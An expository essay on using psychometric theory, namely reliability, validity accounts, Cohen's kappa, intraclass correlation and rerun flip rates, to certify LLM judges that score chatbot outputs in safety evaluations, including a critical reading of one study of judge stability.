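# Psychometric Tests as a Standard for Certifying LLM Judges

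## What an LLM judge is and what educational testing asks of a measuring instrument

An LLM judge is a large language model that scores or labels another model's output, using a fixed prompt, a written rubric and fixed settings. (A large language model is a program trained on a great deal of text to write text piece by piece; ChatGPT and Claude run on such models.) Researchers first tried these judges on tasks like grading machine-written summaries, because human graders are slow and cost money. Developers now use them to measure a model's performance, give feedback that improves it, and label or generate data (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025, *Neither Valid nor Reliable*). In safety work, a judge may decide whether a chatbot's answer is harmful, honest, or careful enough for a user in distress, and a developer may rely on thousands of such decisions when deciding whether to release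 the chatbot.

Anyone who relies on those decisions has reason to ask whether the judge is any good. People who set school and university exams have asked the same about exams and examiners for more than a century, and researchers are now starting to apply their theory of measurement, psychometrics, to LLM judges. Its best-known equation goes back to a remark about graders. Denny Borsboom's *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement* recounts that in 1888 Francis Edgeworth proposed to treat "the mean judgement of competent critics as the true judgment", and each critic's departure from that mean as error.

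### One judging call, from transcript to printed figure

Suppose a developer wants to know how often its chatbot helps people do harm. Its staff write 500 risky requests and collect one response to each from the chatbot, which is the graded model in this example. A script then sends the judge one message per response. Each message contains the transcript (request and response), the rubric, and instructions that explain the task and tell the judge to give a label followed by a one-sentence reason. The rubric might define a response as harmful if it contains steps, quantities or sources that a person could act on. The script also specifies the judge's exact model version, a length limit, whether the judge reasons in writing before it answers, and the temperature, a number that controls how much chance enters the choice of each word.

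The judge sends back a few lines of text, and the script looks for the label in them and stores it as the verdict. If the script finds no label, a fallback rule determines whether it asks again, drops the response, or counts it as harmless. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) includes parse status and fallback behaviour in its definition of judge reliability. Suppose the 500 calls yield 23 verdicts of "harmful", and the safety report gives a harmful-response rate of 4.6%. If the fallback rule counted ten responses as harmless because the judge's outputs were unreadable, and all ten responses were in fact harmful, the rate should have been 6.6%, but a reader of the report could not tell.

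A judge may also give a score from 1 to 10 instead of a label, choose the better of two responses, or rank a whole list. It may have a reference answer to compare against, and several judges may vote.

LLM judging maps fairly well onto an essay exam. The response is the examinee, since the score describes it. The rubric is the test, and the judge is the examiner. Changing the rubric therefore changes the test, even when its name stays the same. Chehbouni and colleagues give an example from SummEval, a collection of summaries with human ratings that researchers use to check LLM judges. Its human raters worked from a short definition of fluency and scored five summaries side by side, each from 1 to 5. Three later papers gave LLM judges the same task and all reported on "fluency", but one kept that definition, one wrote its own and one gave none. The scales ran variously from 1 to 3, 1 to 5,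 1 to 10 and 1 to 100.

### True scores, error and reliability

Classical test theory, the oldest part of psychometrics, starts from one line:

X = T + E

X is the score an item gets. T is its true score, the average it would get over endless repetitions of the same measurement. E is the difference between X and T, which averages zero by construction. For human examinees the repetitions are imaginary, because people remember, learn and get tired. The standard 1968 textbook by Frederic Lord and Melvin Novick therefore used a thought experiment, which Borsboom discusses, in which someone asks a Mr. Brown whether he favours the United Nations, washes his brains, and asks him again, many times over. His true score is the proportion of favourable answers. A language model keeps no memory between separate calls, so a developer who reruns a judging request comes close to carrying out this experiment.

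The term "true score" is misleading because T is the judge's average verdict over repeated runs, which can be wrong. If a judge calls a harmless response harmful in nine reruns out of ten, the response has a true score of 0.9 on a scale where 1 means harmful.

Across a whole test bank, the set of responses on which someone tests the judge, T and E are uncorrelated, so their variances add: var(X) = var(T) + var(E). Reliability is the share that comes from real differences between the items:

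reliability = var(T) / var(X)

If scores on a ten-point scale have a variance of 5, and 3 of that is error, reliability is 2/5, or 0.40.

Reliability puts a ceiling on how well the scores can correlate with anything else. Call the other thing Y; it might be expert ratings of the same responses. Random error in X has no connection with Y, so only T contributes to the covariance, while the error still inflates the spread of X in the denominator. It follows that

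corr(X, Y) = corr(T, Y) × √reliability

Since corr(T, Y) cannot exceed 1, a judge with reliability 0.40 cannot correlate with expert ratings at more than √0.40, or about 0.63, however closely its average verdicts follow them. With reliability 0.70, the ceiling is about 0.84. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) uses the psychometric convention of 0.70 as the minimum acceptable reliability. The ceiling holds only if the judge's error is uncorrelated with Y. If a developer used the judge's own earlier output as the "expert" ratings and compared that same output with them, the correlation would be perfect whatever the judge's reliability.

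A judge can be highly reliable and still be wrong. The textbook chapter *Reliability*, from the Stanford AIMS Lab, gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high. A judge that adds one point to every score has the same kind of error. The added point doesn't change var(T), var(X) or the correlation with expert ratings, but every response within a point below the pass mark now passes. A judge that scores honesty by counting words has a reliability of 1, because its reruns agree perfectly, but its scores have nothing to do with honesty. Chehbouni and colleagues follow standard measurement theory in treating random error as a matter of reliability and systematic error as a matter of validity.

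### Four accounts of validity

Psychologists have disagreed for seventy years about what validity is, and the dispute matters for LLM judges because a certificate would state something different under each definition.

The modern discussion of test validity starts with *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955). Cronbach and Meehl had both served on an American Psychological Association committee that set out to decide what a publisher should investigate before releasing a test. Some tests have an obvious criterion. If an employer wants to predict factory output, the psychologist correlates test scores with output. For other tests, the psychologist can show that the questions fairly sample a known body of material. Neither method works for a test of anxiety, which has no criterion that everyone accepts as adequate. Anxiety is a construct, which Cronbach and Meehl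 define as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". To validate such a test, the psychologist writes down the web of relations expected from theory about the construct, which they call a nomological network, and checks whether the scores fit.

In their example, a test correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. That alone could mean that the test measures anxiety or academic ambition. But the test also correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, while its correlations with social class and career aims are negligible, so ambition looks unlikely. A developer could make the same kind of argument for an honesty judge by showing that its scores drop when a response contradicts the files the graded model has just read, agree with other ways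 of catching false statements, and do not vary with politeness or length.

Cronbach and Meehl made two points that bear directly on certification. They held that stable scores on a retest may count for or against an interpretation, depending on what the theory says about the construct. They also thought testers should state the degree of a test's validity rather than conclude that it "is valid." In their example, if creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, then at least 0.40², or 16%, of the test's reliable variance is irrelevant to creativity. The same calculation applies to the correlation between an LLM judge's helpfulness scores and word count, provided helpfulness is defined as independent of length.

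Samuel Messick of the Educational Testing Service widened the idea. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), he argued that validity belongs to the meaning people give to scores and the actions they take on them, not to the test itself, so an instrument can be valid for one use but not another. He named two ways scores can go wrong. Construct underrepresentation occurs when the test is too narrow, as when a harmfulness rubric covers only harmful instructions and misses a response that persuades someone to self-harm. Construct-irrelevant variance occurs when something the test isn't meant to measure affects the scores, as when a judge marks down a harmless answer because its subject sounds alarming.

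Messick also counted the social consequences of testing as evidence about validity, which is the most contested part of his view. Accounts of it often omit his condition that harm counts against validity only when it comes from bad measurement. For example, a judge is less valid if its errors keep a good medical chatbot off the market, but whether to keep out a chatbot that the judge assessed correctly is a question of policy.

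A similar view is now official. According to NCME's *Testing Standards* page, three American bodies have jointly published the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* since 1966. The *Standards* define validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support an interpretation of scores for a proposed use. Shepard (2016) defends this definition as a real consensus after a century of disagreement.

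That still leaves a tester wondering which evidence to collect. Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, complained that the literature explained in detail how to run a validity study and hardly at all which study to run. He compared its readers to airline passengers whose pilot has lost his compass and radio but reports a strong tail wind and excellent time. His remedy was to write out the interpretation as an argument, step by step from score to decision, and then to look for evidence on the weakest steps. He called the chain itself the interpretive argument, and the case for believing it the validity argument. For the chatbot with the 4.6% rate the chain might run like this:

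1. Each verdict is the one that the rubric calls for.
2. Reruns, or an equally good wording of the prompt, would have given about the same count.
3. The 500 requests resemble what real users will ask closely enough for the rate to carry over.
4. A rate of that size is low enough to justify release, given what harm and delay would cost.

Repeating the judge's calls provides evidence on step 2 but very little on the other steps. Step 4 is at most partly about measurement, and no property of the judge could settle it.

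Borsboom thinks this development was a mistake. *The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) offers a much shorter definition: a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. On this view, evidence, interpretation and consequences are all part of finding out whether a test is valid, which people have confused with validity itself. The dissertation argues against Cronbach and Meehl that psychology has few theories precise enough to define a construct by its relations. It adds that, on their account, a test of attitudes could count as valid even if attitudes did not exist, as long as the correlations matched the theory's predictions.

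On Borsboom's causal account, validity is not a matter of degree, and the square root of reliability does not cap it. That cap still applies to correlations, because it follows from algebra, but a causal relation is not a correlation coefficient. A bathroom scale with a loose spring gives scattered readings, yet weight still causes them. The Stanford AIMS Lab takes the more common view that a procedure which gives different results every time cannot be measuring anything. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because scores that are pure noise also fail Borsboom's causal condition, while scores that are partly noise may meet it.

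The causal definition of validity is practical for LLM judges because a researcher can edit a text but cannot edit a person's intelligence. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) bases its test on such edits. A valid judge must keep its verdict when a small edit leaves the quality being judged unchanged, and change its verdict when a small edit alters that quality.

The definition is also too loose to serve as a standard by itself. If we grant that honesty exists, a judge whose honesty scores depend mostly on length and very slightly on honesty would meet it. Borsboom accepts this kind of result and leaves the question of how well a test measures to the technical literature. Someone deciding whether to use the judge needs that question answered, and so must again consider degrees of error and an intended use. The Messick and Kane view therefore seems the better guide to what a certificate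 should say, though Borsboom's is the better guide to what experiment to run first.

### Gold labels and Cohen's kappa

Checking a judge against a criterion requires gold labels, which are the verdicts taken as correct. Experts can set these labels by reading each response. A researcher can also build an item so that its label is known in advance, for example by planting a false statement in an otherwise accurate answer. Expert labels can be wrong, and Chehbouni and colleagues doubt that much of the human grading in this field was sound enough to serve as a standard.

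Plain percentage agreement with the gold labels flatters a judge when one label is rare. Here is an invented judge on 100 responses.

| | Gold: harmful | Gold: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: harmful | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Judge: harmless | 4 | 86 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

They agree on 92 responses. But two raters who each say "harmful" a tenth of the time, at random, would agree on 82 of them: 0.1 × 0.1 for harmful plus 0.9 × 0.9 for harmless. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance the judge covers:

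κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance. In this case κ = (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.56. A judge that called every response harmless would agree with the gold labels 90% of the time and have a kappa of zero. Kappa treats the two sides alike, so the same 0.56 would result if the judge were right and the experts wrong. It also merges the four missed harmful responses with the four false alarms, and for a safety decision missing 40% of the harmful responses is probably the number to worry about.

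*VERA-MH* (2026), an evaluation in which LLM judges rate simulated mental-health conversations for safety, reports chance-corrected agreement of this general kind. Agreement was 0.77 among practising clinicians trained on the rubric, at least 0.77 between clinicians and LLM judges, and 0.78 among LLM judges. The judges therefore agreed with the clinicians about as well as the clinicians agreed with each other, which is good evidence that an LLM judge could stand in for a clinician in rating conversations like these. An overall coefficient doesn't show which conversations the raters disagreed on, or whether those were the dangerous ones.

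### The proposal to certify judges

Several recent papers go beyond measuring judges and begin to set conditions on them. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* first tests whether a judge is consistent, without using human labels, and compares it with human graders only if it passes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* splits reliability into four parts, including accuracy of judgment, resistance to known biases and a protocol that others can audit. *PReMISE* (2026) treats the rubric as a measurement specification and checks whether each criterion covers a single behaviour, does not contradict itself, and gives conditions for high and low scores that are concrete enough to apply.

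Put together, these suggest a standard with three conditions. Certify a judge if

- it is repeatable, so that the same request gets the same verdict on a rerun, or nearly always does;
- there is evidence that its scores measure the construct they claim to measure;
- its rubric is public.

Here, certifying a judge means recording that people may use it in a stated configuration for a stated purpose. The configuration must include everything in the judging call that could change a verdict: the model version, prompt, rubric, settings, and the script's rules for reading the output.

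The second condition may be too strict for some LLM judges, depending on the quality they score. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of how psychologists use language models, argues that the burden of proof should grow with the claim. When a model is only a tool for classifying text, accuracy against a given criterion and stable output may be enough, but construct validation becomes necessary when researchers make claims about the model's own psychology. An LLM judge is a tool, and Lin's lighter requirement seems right for one that decides whether a program passes its tests. It works less well for qualities such as "harmful" or "honest", because there the criterion itself is in doubt, and Cronbach and Meehl invented construct validation for that situation.

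A certificate for a judge also differs from a certificate for the model it grades. An exam board that approves an examiner has not passed any of the candidates. In the invented example, the judge's certificate would cover how far one can trust its label on a single response. The 4.6% is a claim about the chatbot, which is the examinee, with the 500 responses as its answer papers. That claim depends on the choice of requests as much as on the grading. Even a judge that never made a mistake would give a useless rate if the staff had written 500 easy requests. Conversely, a judge with a known and steady bias might fail a strict certification, but a developer who corrected for the bias could still get a sound estimate of the chatbot's rate.

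## What rerunning a judge measures, and what a stable score means

Repeatability is the easiest of the three proposed conditions to test. A developer sends the judge the same request fifty times, changes nothing between runs, and tallies the verdicts. This requires no gold labels. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source test suite from the RAND Corporation that includes such a check, called stochastic stability. The software duplicates items and compares the judge's outputs on the copies. Since the copies are identical, any difference in the outputs must come from the judge or the machines it runs on.

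Interpreting the count takes more care because several mechanisms make verdicts vary, and a developer can switch some of them off without improving the judge.

### Why identical requests get different verdicts

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position it computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the software then picks one. At temperature 1, the software picks at random according to those probabilities. Lower temperatures increase the chance of picking the most likely token, and at temperature 0 the software always picks it. Suppose a judge writes its label first, and the model gives "violation" a probability of 0.8. The judge will return "violation" on about eight runs in ten at temperature 1 and, in theory, on every run at temperature 0.

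Many judges write out their reasoning before they give a label, so chance affects the reasoning too. One run may start with the dose that a response mentions, another with the response's advice to see a doctor, and each may build on its start until one label is almost certain. The two runs can therefore end in opposite verdicts, even though the model gives its label a probability close to 1 when it writes it in each run.

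With older models, a developer could remove most of this variation by setting the temperature to 0. Several current models no longer allow that. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* requires developers to omit the temperature setting unless they turn reasoning off, which GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't allow. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* also tells developers to omit temperature. Reasoning is always on in those models and, according to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, in Claude Opus 5.5 too. Anyone who uses one of these models as a judge has to accept whatever sampling the provider applies.

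Temperature 0 doesn't guarantee identical output, because computers round the results of arithmetic, and the order of addition can affect the rounding. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A model's token probabilities come from a huge number of such sums, so the order of addition can change them slightly.

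*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, explains why that order changes between identical requests. A server groups the requests that arrive together, and the size of the group determines how the chip splits up its sums. The group size depends on other customers' traffic, so the order can change even when the developer sends the same request. Many engineers had blamed parallel processors that finish in an unpredictable sequence. The lab showed that this is not the main cause, since the same calculation on the same batch of requests gives the same result down to the last bit.

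To measure the effect, the lab asked a large Qwen model (open-weight, from Alibaba) about Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City", and the answers diverged further after that. When the lab switched to routines that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

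Such differences can grow larger over long reasoning. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 paper on the effects of batch size and hardware, reports that small rounding differences in early tokens can cascade into different chains of thought. According to the summary in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), accuracy at temperature 0 on a set of competition mathematics problems varied by up to 9% across twelve configurations, and reasoning models' outputs diverged on essentially every problem within about a hundred tokens.

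Engineers can remove this source of variation, but doing so slows the model down. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, its routines lengthened a run on a small model from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for SGLang, a program for serving language models. Moving the judge to another type of chip can still change the output, a problem that the 2026 paper tries to solve. Developers who run an open-weight judge on their own servers can adopt these fixes, but those who call a commercial model depend on the provider to adopt them.

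Rounding probably matters little for a judge that writes only a label. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) examined token probabilities in four models small enough to run on one chip. They found that rounding noticeably shifted probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 but shifted those near 0 or 1 much less. They also expect rounding to affect shorter answers less. So at temperature 0, rounding should change a label-first judge's verdict only when the two labels are nearly tied.

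### Flip rate, self-agreement and intraclass correlation

The flip rate of an item is the share of runs that depart from its commonest verdict:

flip rate = 1 − (count of the commonest verdict) / (number of runs)

Self-agreement is the chance that two runs give the same verdict. If the judge returns label k with probability p_k, then

self-agreement = Σ p_k²

Flip rate and self-agreement are easy to confuse. A judge that returns "violation" on an item with probability 0.8, and "no violation" otherwise, has a flip rate of 20% on that item, because 20% of its runs depart from its usual verdict. Its self-agreement, the probability that two runs match, is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, so two runs disagree 32% of the time.

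The flip rate also depends on how many runs the tester makes. A single run always has a flip rate of zero. A fair coin has an expected flip rate of about 38% in ten tosses and 44% in fifty. Both are below 50% because chance usually produces more of one side than the other. With three labels, the flip rate can reach two thirds.

For numerical scores, testers often use the intraclass correlation, or ICC. In its simplest form it is

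ICC = (variance between items) / (variance between items + variance within items)

where the variance within items is the spread of scores that one item gets over its reruns. This is the reliability of classical test theory, with reruns as the repetitions.

The ICC helps testers avoid a mistake that the other two figures allow, which is to call a judge reliable because it gives nearly every response the same label. Suppose a judge ignores the responses and labels 5% of them harmful at random. Its labels will match across two runs 90.5% of the time (0.05² + 0.95² = 0.905), but its ICC is zero because no response tends to score higher than any other. Testers who work with labels can instead use a statistic that corrects for chance agreement. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) reports percentage agreement over repeated runs together with Fleiss' kappa,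 a relative of Cohen's kappa that allows more than two ratings per item.

### Fifty reruns of 29 comparisons

For *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) wrote 29 tasks in ten categories, including coding, ethics and general knowledge, and took one answer to each from GPT-4o-mini and one from GPT-4o. Two small OpenAI models, now several generations old, served as judges. At temperature 1, each judge compared each pair of answers 50 times, returning A, B or a tie, and separately scored each answer from 1 to 10, also 50 times. Yagubyan says most earlier work used five runs or fewer. He then repeated the comparisons ten times at temperature 0.

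| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Mean flip rate, temperature 1 | 13.3% | 13.9% |
| Median flip rate | 4% | 6% |
| Highest flip rate | 46% | 56% |
| Tasks above 20% | 8 of 29 | 8 of 29 |
| Tasks with no flips | 11 of 29 | 14 of 29 |
| Mean flip rate, temperature 0 | 2.8% | 7.9% |
| ICC of the 1–10 scores | 0.58 | 0.77 |

(The counts of tasks with no flips come from the task-by-task results in the paper's appendix. Its summary table gives 8 and 10, which seems to be a slip.)

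The headline figure of 13.6% is the mean over both judges, but few tasks have a rate close to it. On most tasks, the judge almost never departed from its usual verdict, and the eight tasks above 20% account for about three quarters of all departures. A developer who knew only the mean might run every comparison three times, but it would be better to run most comparisons once and a few many times.

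Yagubyan writes that roughly one in seven evaluations would change on a rerun, but that figure is the flip rate, the chance that a run departs from the majority. The chance that two runs disagree is higher, at 18% or more for each judge based on the appendix's figures. He also describes the task with a 56% flip rate as worse than a fair coin, but ties were a third possible outcome, and a judge choosing at random among three labels would flip about two thirds of the time.

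The scores varied too. For both judges together, 45% of the variance was within items. A single score had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, which gives a 95% margin of about ±1.2 points. So if one run gives 8 to one answer and 9 to another, that is weak evidence that the judge would rate the second higher on average.

These numbers may not carry over to other judges. Yagubyan chose the pairs to be close, and the judges' average scores for the two sets of answers were 9.3 and 9.4. He calls this a stress test, and pairs with an obvious winner should flip less. Both judges also come from one provider. The comparison results may be a poor guide to a judge that labels single responses by a rubric, as in the chatbot example, because such a judge could be more or less consistent than these two.

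More awkwardly, Yagubyan shuffled the order of the two answers from run to run. Shuffling is good practice for choosing a winner fairly, but it meant that the repeated requests were not identical. A judge with no randomness that always picks the first answer would have a flip rate of about 50% under shuffling, which a reader would take for pure noise. Some of the 40-odd per cent flip rates in the study could come from this kind of position bias, and the study cannot separate it from randomness.

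The same doubt applies to the temperature-0 results. GPT-4.1-mini still flipped on 7 of the 29 tasks, and on one of them it split evenly. Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to rounding and batching on OpenAI's servers, but does not say that the order of the answers stayed fixed in this part of the study. If the order varied, a preference for the first answer could produce an even split even at temperature 0. The drop in flip rate from temperature 1 may also be slightly exaggerated, because the ten runs at temperature 0 give a lower expected flip rate than fifty would on a closely divided task. But GPT-4o-mini's drop from 13.3% to 2.8% is far too large to come from that alone, so sampling must have caused most of its flips.

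### How many votes a majority needs

The usual remedy for flips is to run the judge several times and take the majority. Suppose again that the judge returns "violation" with probability 0.8. The majority of five runs is "violation" if at least three are, which happens with probability

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.94

That is a good return on four extra calls. The return shrinks quickly as p, the probability of the likelier label, approaches one half. For a 95% chance that the majority lands on the likelier label, the number of votes is roughly

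n ≈ 2.7 × p(1 − p) / (p − 0.5)²

The gap between p and one half enters squared, so halving the gap takes about four times as many votes.

| Probability of the likelier label | Two runs agree | Majority of five gives that label | Votes needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 91% | over 99% | 1 |
| 0.80 | 68% | 94% | 7 |
| 0.60 | 52% | 68% | about 65 |
| 0.55 | 51% | 59% | about 270 |
| 0.51 | 50% | 52% | about 6,800 |

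Yagubyan estimated the same thing from his data by drawing random subsets of the 50 runs and checking how often the subset's majority matched the majority of all 50. One run matched 86.6% of the time. Three runs reached 90%, and 11 runs reached 95%.

Those figures are averages over tasks, and the table shows that the tasks differ widely. On the 14 tasks where the two judges' mean flip rate was under 10%, three votes were enough for 95%. On the other 15 tasks, 15 votes reached only 90%, and 50 votes fell short of 95%. Eleven votes are therefore more than the first group needs and too few for the second. Yagubyan suggests a first pass of five to ten runs to find the divided comparisons, then 20 to 50 runs on those. This seems sensible for items near 0.6 or 0.7. For an item at 0.51, finding the more likely label would take more runs than a developer would accept, and the answer may not be useful.

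### The average, the majority and the whole distribution

In classical test theory, these votes estimate a true score. Lord and Novick define it with a thought experiment in which a person, Mr. Brown, answers the same question endlessly. His answers would form his propensity distribution, and the true score is the mean of that distribution. Critics such as Borsboom have asked what a quantity defined by an impossible experiment can mean.

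That objection has little force for an LLM judge, because a developer can draw as many verdicts from the propensity distribution as it can pay for. The Stanford AIMS Lab makes a weaker version of this point, calling sampling above temperature 0 the closest analogue in AI evaluation to classical test-retest error. The provider must not change the model between calls. Server traffic also affects rounding, so strictly speaking, the distribution describes the judge under the servers' usual load. These problems are small compared with the obstacles to rerunning a test on a person.

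The textbook takes the mean as the score. A developer who votes takes the most frequent verdict instead, and the two can lead to very different reports. Return to the chatbot with 500 responses and 23 verdicts of "harmful". Suppose that if the staff had rerun the judge many times, they would have found this:

- 459 responses that the judge always labels harmless
- 11 responses that it always labels harmful
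- 30 responses that it labels harmful with probability 0.4

A single run gives 11 + 30 × 0.4 = 23 harmful verdicts on average, or 4.6% of the 500 responses. With many votes per response, the 30 divided responses all come out harmless, and the rate falls to 2.2%. With five votes, a divided response gets a harmful majority 32% of the time, and the expected rate is 4.1%. The number of votes can therefore halve the figure in the safety report even when the chatbot, rubric and judge model stay the same, so the judge's stated configuration should include it along with the temperature.

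Which rate is right depends on how experts would label those 30 responses, which rerunning the judge cannot show. If they would label 12 of them harmful, the single noisy run gives the correct rate on average, and the stable majority procedure misses more than half of the harmful responses. If they would label all 30 harmless, the majority procedure gives the correct rate.

For estimating a rate, the mean seems the better default because it uses the information in divided verdicts and does not drift as the number of votes grows. A decision about one response, such as whether to block it, requires a single label, and a majority vote is a reasonable way to choose it when the two kinds of error are about equally serious. If missing a harmful response is much worse than a false alarm, a developer should act on a lower share of "harmful" votes, perhaps two in ten. That rule requires the whole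 distribution of votes. Storing the counts adds almost nothing to the cost of the calls, and anyone can compute the mean or the majority from them later.

Random variation also matters less for a rate than for a single verdict. In the example, the count from one run would usually fall between about 18 and 28, or 3.6% to 5.6%. A new set of 500 requests of the same kind would typically change the count by more than that. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for German public administration, the judge, GPT-4o mini, scored 200 instances per task ten times. The 95% intervals for the mean scores were between 0.009 and 0.021 wide, narrow enough to tell strong models from weak ones but about as wide as the typical gap between adjacent models in the ranking. *MÖVE* therefore advises readers to treat the ranking as broad tiers.

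### A borderline response or a noisy judge

Suppose a judge evaluates one response 50 times and returns "violation" 25 times and "no violation" 25 times. The response may lie on the rubric's boundary, in which case a panel of careful experts might split as well, and the even split is informative. Or the response may be a clear violation that the judge handles badly. The propensity distribution is the same in both cases, so further reruns of that item cannot distinguish between them.

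Comparing tasks gives a little evidence that judges flip on close calls. Noise that affected every request equally would cause some flips on every task, but one of Yagubyan's judges never flipped on 11 of the tasks and the other never flipped on 14. Tasks where the two answers had nearly equal scores often had high flip rates. Knowledge and roleplay tasks were stable for both judges, while coding tasks were not.

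The two judges mostly flipped on different tasks, whereas they should have flipped on the same ones if the flips came mainly from how close the answers were. Each had a flip rate above 20% on eight tasks, but only two of those tasks were the same for both, about as many as chance would give. Across all 29 tasks, the correlation between their flip rates, calculated from the appendix, is about 0.1. One mathematics task had a flip rate of 46% with GPT-4o-mini and zero with GPT-4.1-mini. These results are rough, because there were only 29 tasks and the answers were shuffled, but they suggest that a divided verdict is better evidence of where a particular judge's threshold lies than of a hard case.

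To tell whether the rubric or the judge is causing a split, a developer can read the reasons that the judge writes with its labels. If the "violation" runs all cite one clause of the rubric and the others cite another, the rubric probably needs an order of priority. If the reasons are the same and only the label differs, the fault is more likely in the judge. This evidence is only suggestive, because written reasons don't always reflect what produced a label. Expert labels on the divided items would be better evidence, as would testing whether the split changes after small edits that make the response clearly worse.

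For some judges, token probabilities can reduce the number of runs needed. Fu and colleagues suggest that one run may be enough to estimate how much rounding affects a model, because the probabilities show where rounding could change the output. By the same reasoning, if a judge that gives its label first assigns "violation" a probability of 0.52, one call is enough to detect the near-tie. This fails for a judge that reasons first, since the label can look certain at the end of each run even when the runs disagree. The method is also unavailable with some of the strongest models, because OpenAI requires developers to omit the option for reading token probabilities whenever reasoning is on.

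### How to get a near-perfect coefficient without a better judge

A certificate that sets a minimum for repeatability invites developers to reach the minimum in the cheapest way. For a judge that writes its label first, the cheapest way is the temperature setting, and the effect can be worked out exactly. If the judge gives "violation" a probability of p at temperature 1, then at temperature T the probability becomes

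p_T = p^(1/T) / (p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T))

| Temperature | Item with p = 0.80: "violation" | Two runs agree | Item with p = 0.55: "violation" | Two runs agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 68% | 55% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 94% | 89% | 60% | 52% |
| 0.2 | 99.9% | 99.8% | 73% | 61% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The bottom row ignores rounding. The model, the rubric and the model's evidence about the response are the same in every row. If the second item is harmless, the judge is wrong on 55% of runs at temperature 1 and on all of them at temperature 0, where its repeatability is perfect. The true score is the mean over reruns, so it also changes with temperature. It therefore depends on the judge's whole configuration as well as the response, and is not a fact about the response alone.

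Measurements agree with the arithmetic. Earlier studies cited in *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found that judges gave the same verdict on more than 95% of reruns at temperature 0 and on as few as 70% at temperature 1. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* set the temperature to 0 for most of its tests to maximize repeatability, and then measured how stable the answers were. The resulting figure fairly describes a judge that will run at temperature 0, but a higher figure doesn't show that a judge is better at judging.

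Some inconsistency hardly changes with temperature. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measured how unstable two Qwen judges' preferences were within pairs of answers, and how far their preferences across a set of answers failed to form a consistent ranking. Neither score changed much between temperatures 0.1 and 0.9. On the harder test set, the smaller judge's instability within pairs stayed at 0.378 or 0.379 throughout. The paper presents this as a sign that its measures are robust. It also means a developer could improve the rerun figures by lowering the temperature, while leaving these contradictions largely unchanged.

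SGLang lets a developer attach a random seed to each request, which according to LMSYS makes the output repeatable even above temperature 0. A judge that returns "violation" with probability 0.55 will then return the same verdict every time it is rerun with the same seed, even though another seed might have produced the opposite verdict. A script that saved the first verdict for each response and returned it on every later request would pass the rerun test just as well. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty had raised the general objection by 2024 in *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?*, arguing that deterministic settings make a judge consistent, but its verdict is still a single sample from the model's distribution and may mislead.

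Averaging is a more respectable way to raise the coefficient, because it removes random error instead of hiding it. If reliability is r for one run, then for the average of n runs it is

r_n = n·r / (1 + (n − 1)·r)

Averaging five runs raises the reliability of the judge in the earlier example from 0.40 to 0.77, and the ceiling on its correlation with expert ratings from 0.63 to 0.88. It would raise the reliability of GPT-4o-mini's scores in Yagubyan's study from 0.58 to about 0.87. As n grows, r_n approaches 1 for any judge whose average scores differ at all between responses, including one that scores honesty by length plus random noise. The average converges on the judge's own true score, so if the judge is biased, more runs give the developer a more precise estimate of a biased score.

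Majority voting can make a judge less accurate than a single run. If a judge labels a harmless response "violation" with probability 0.55, one run is right 45% of the time, but a majority vote over 270 runs is right only about 5% of the time. According to Yagubyan, a 100-question benchmark scored with single runs contains about 14 incorrect outcomes, and voting would reduce that to about five. But "incorrect" here means different from the judge's own 50-run majority, so without gold labels, some of the 14 may be correct.

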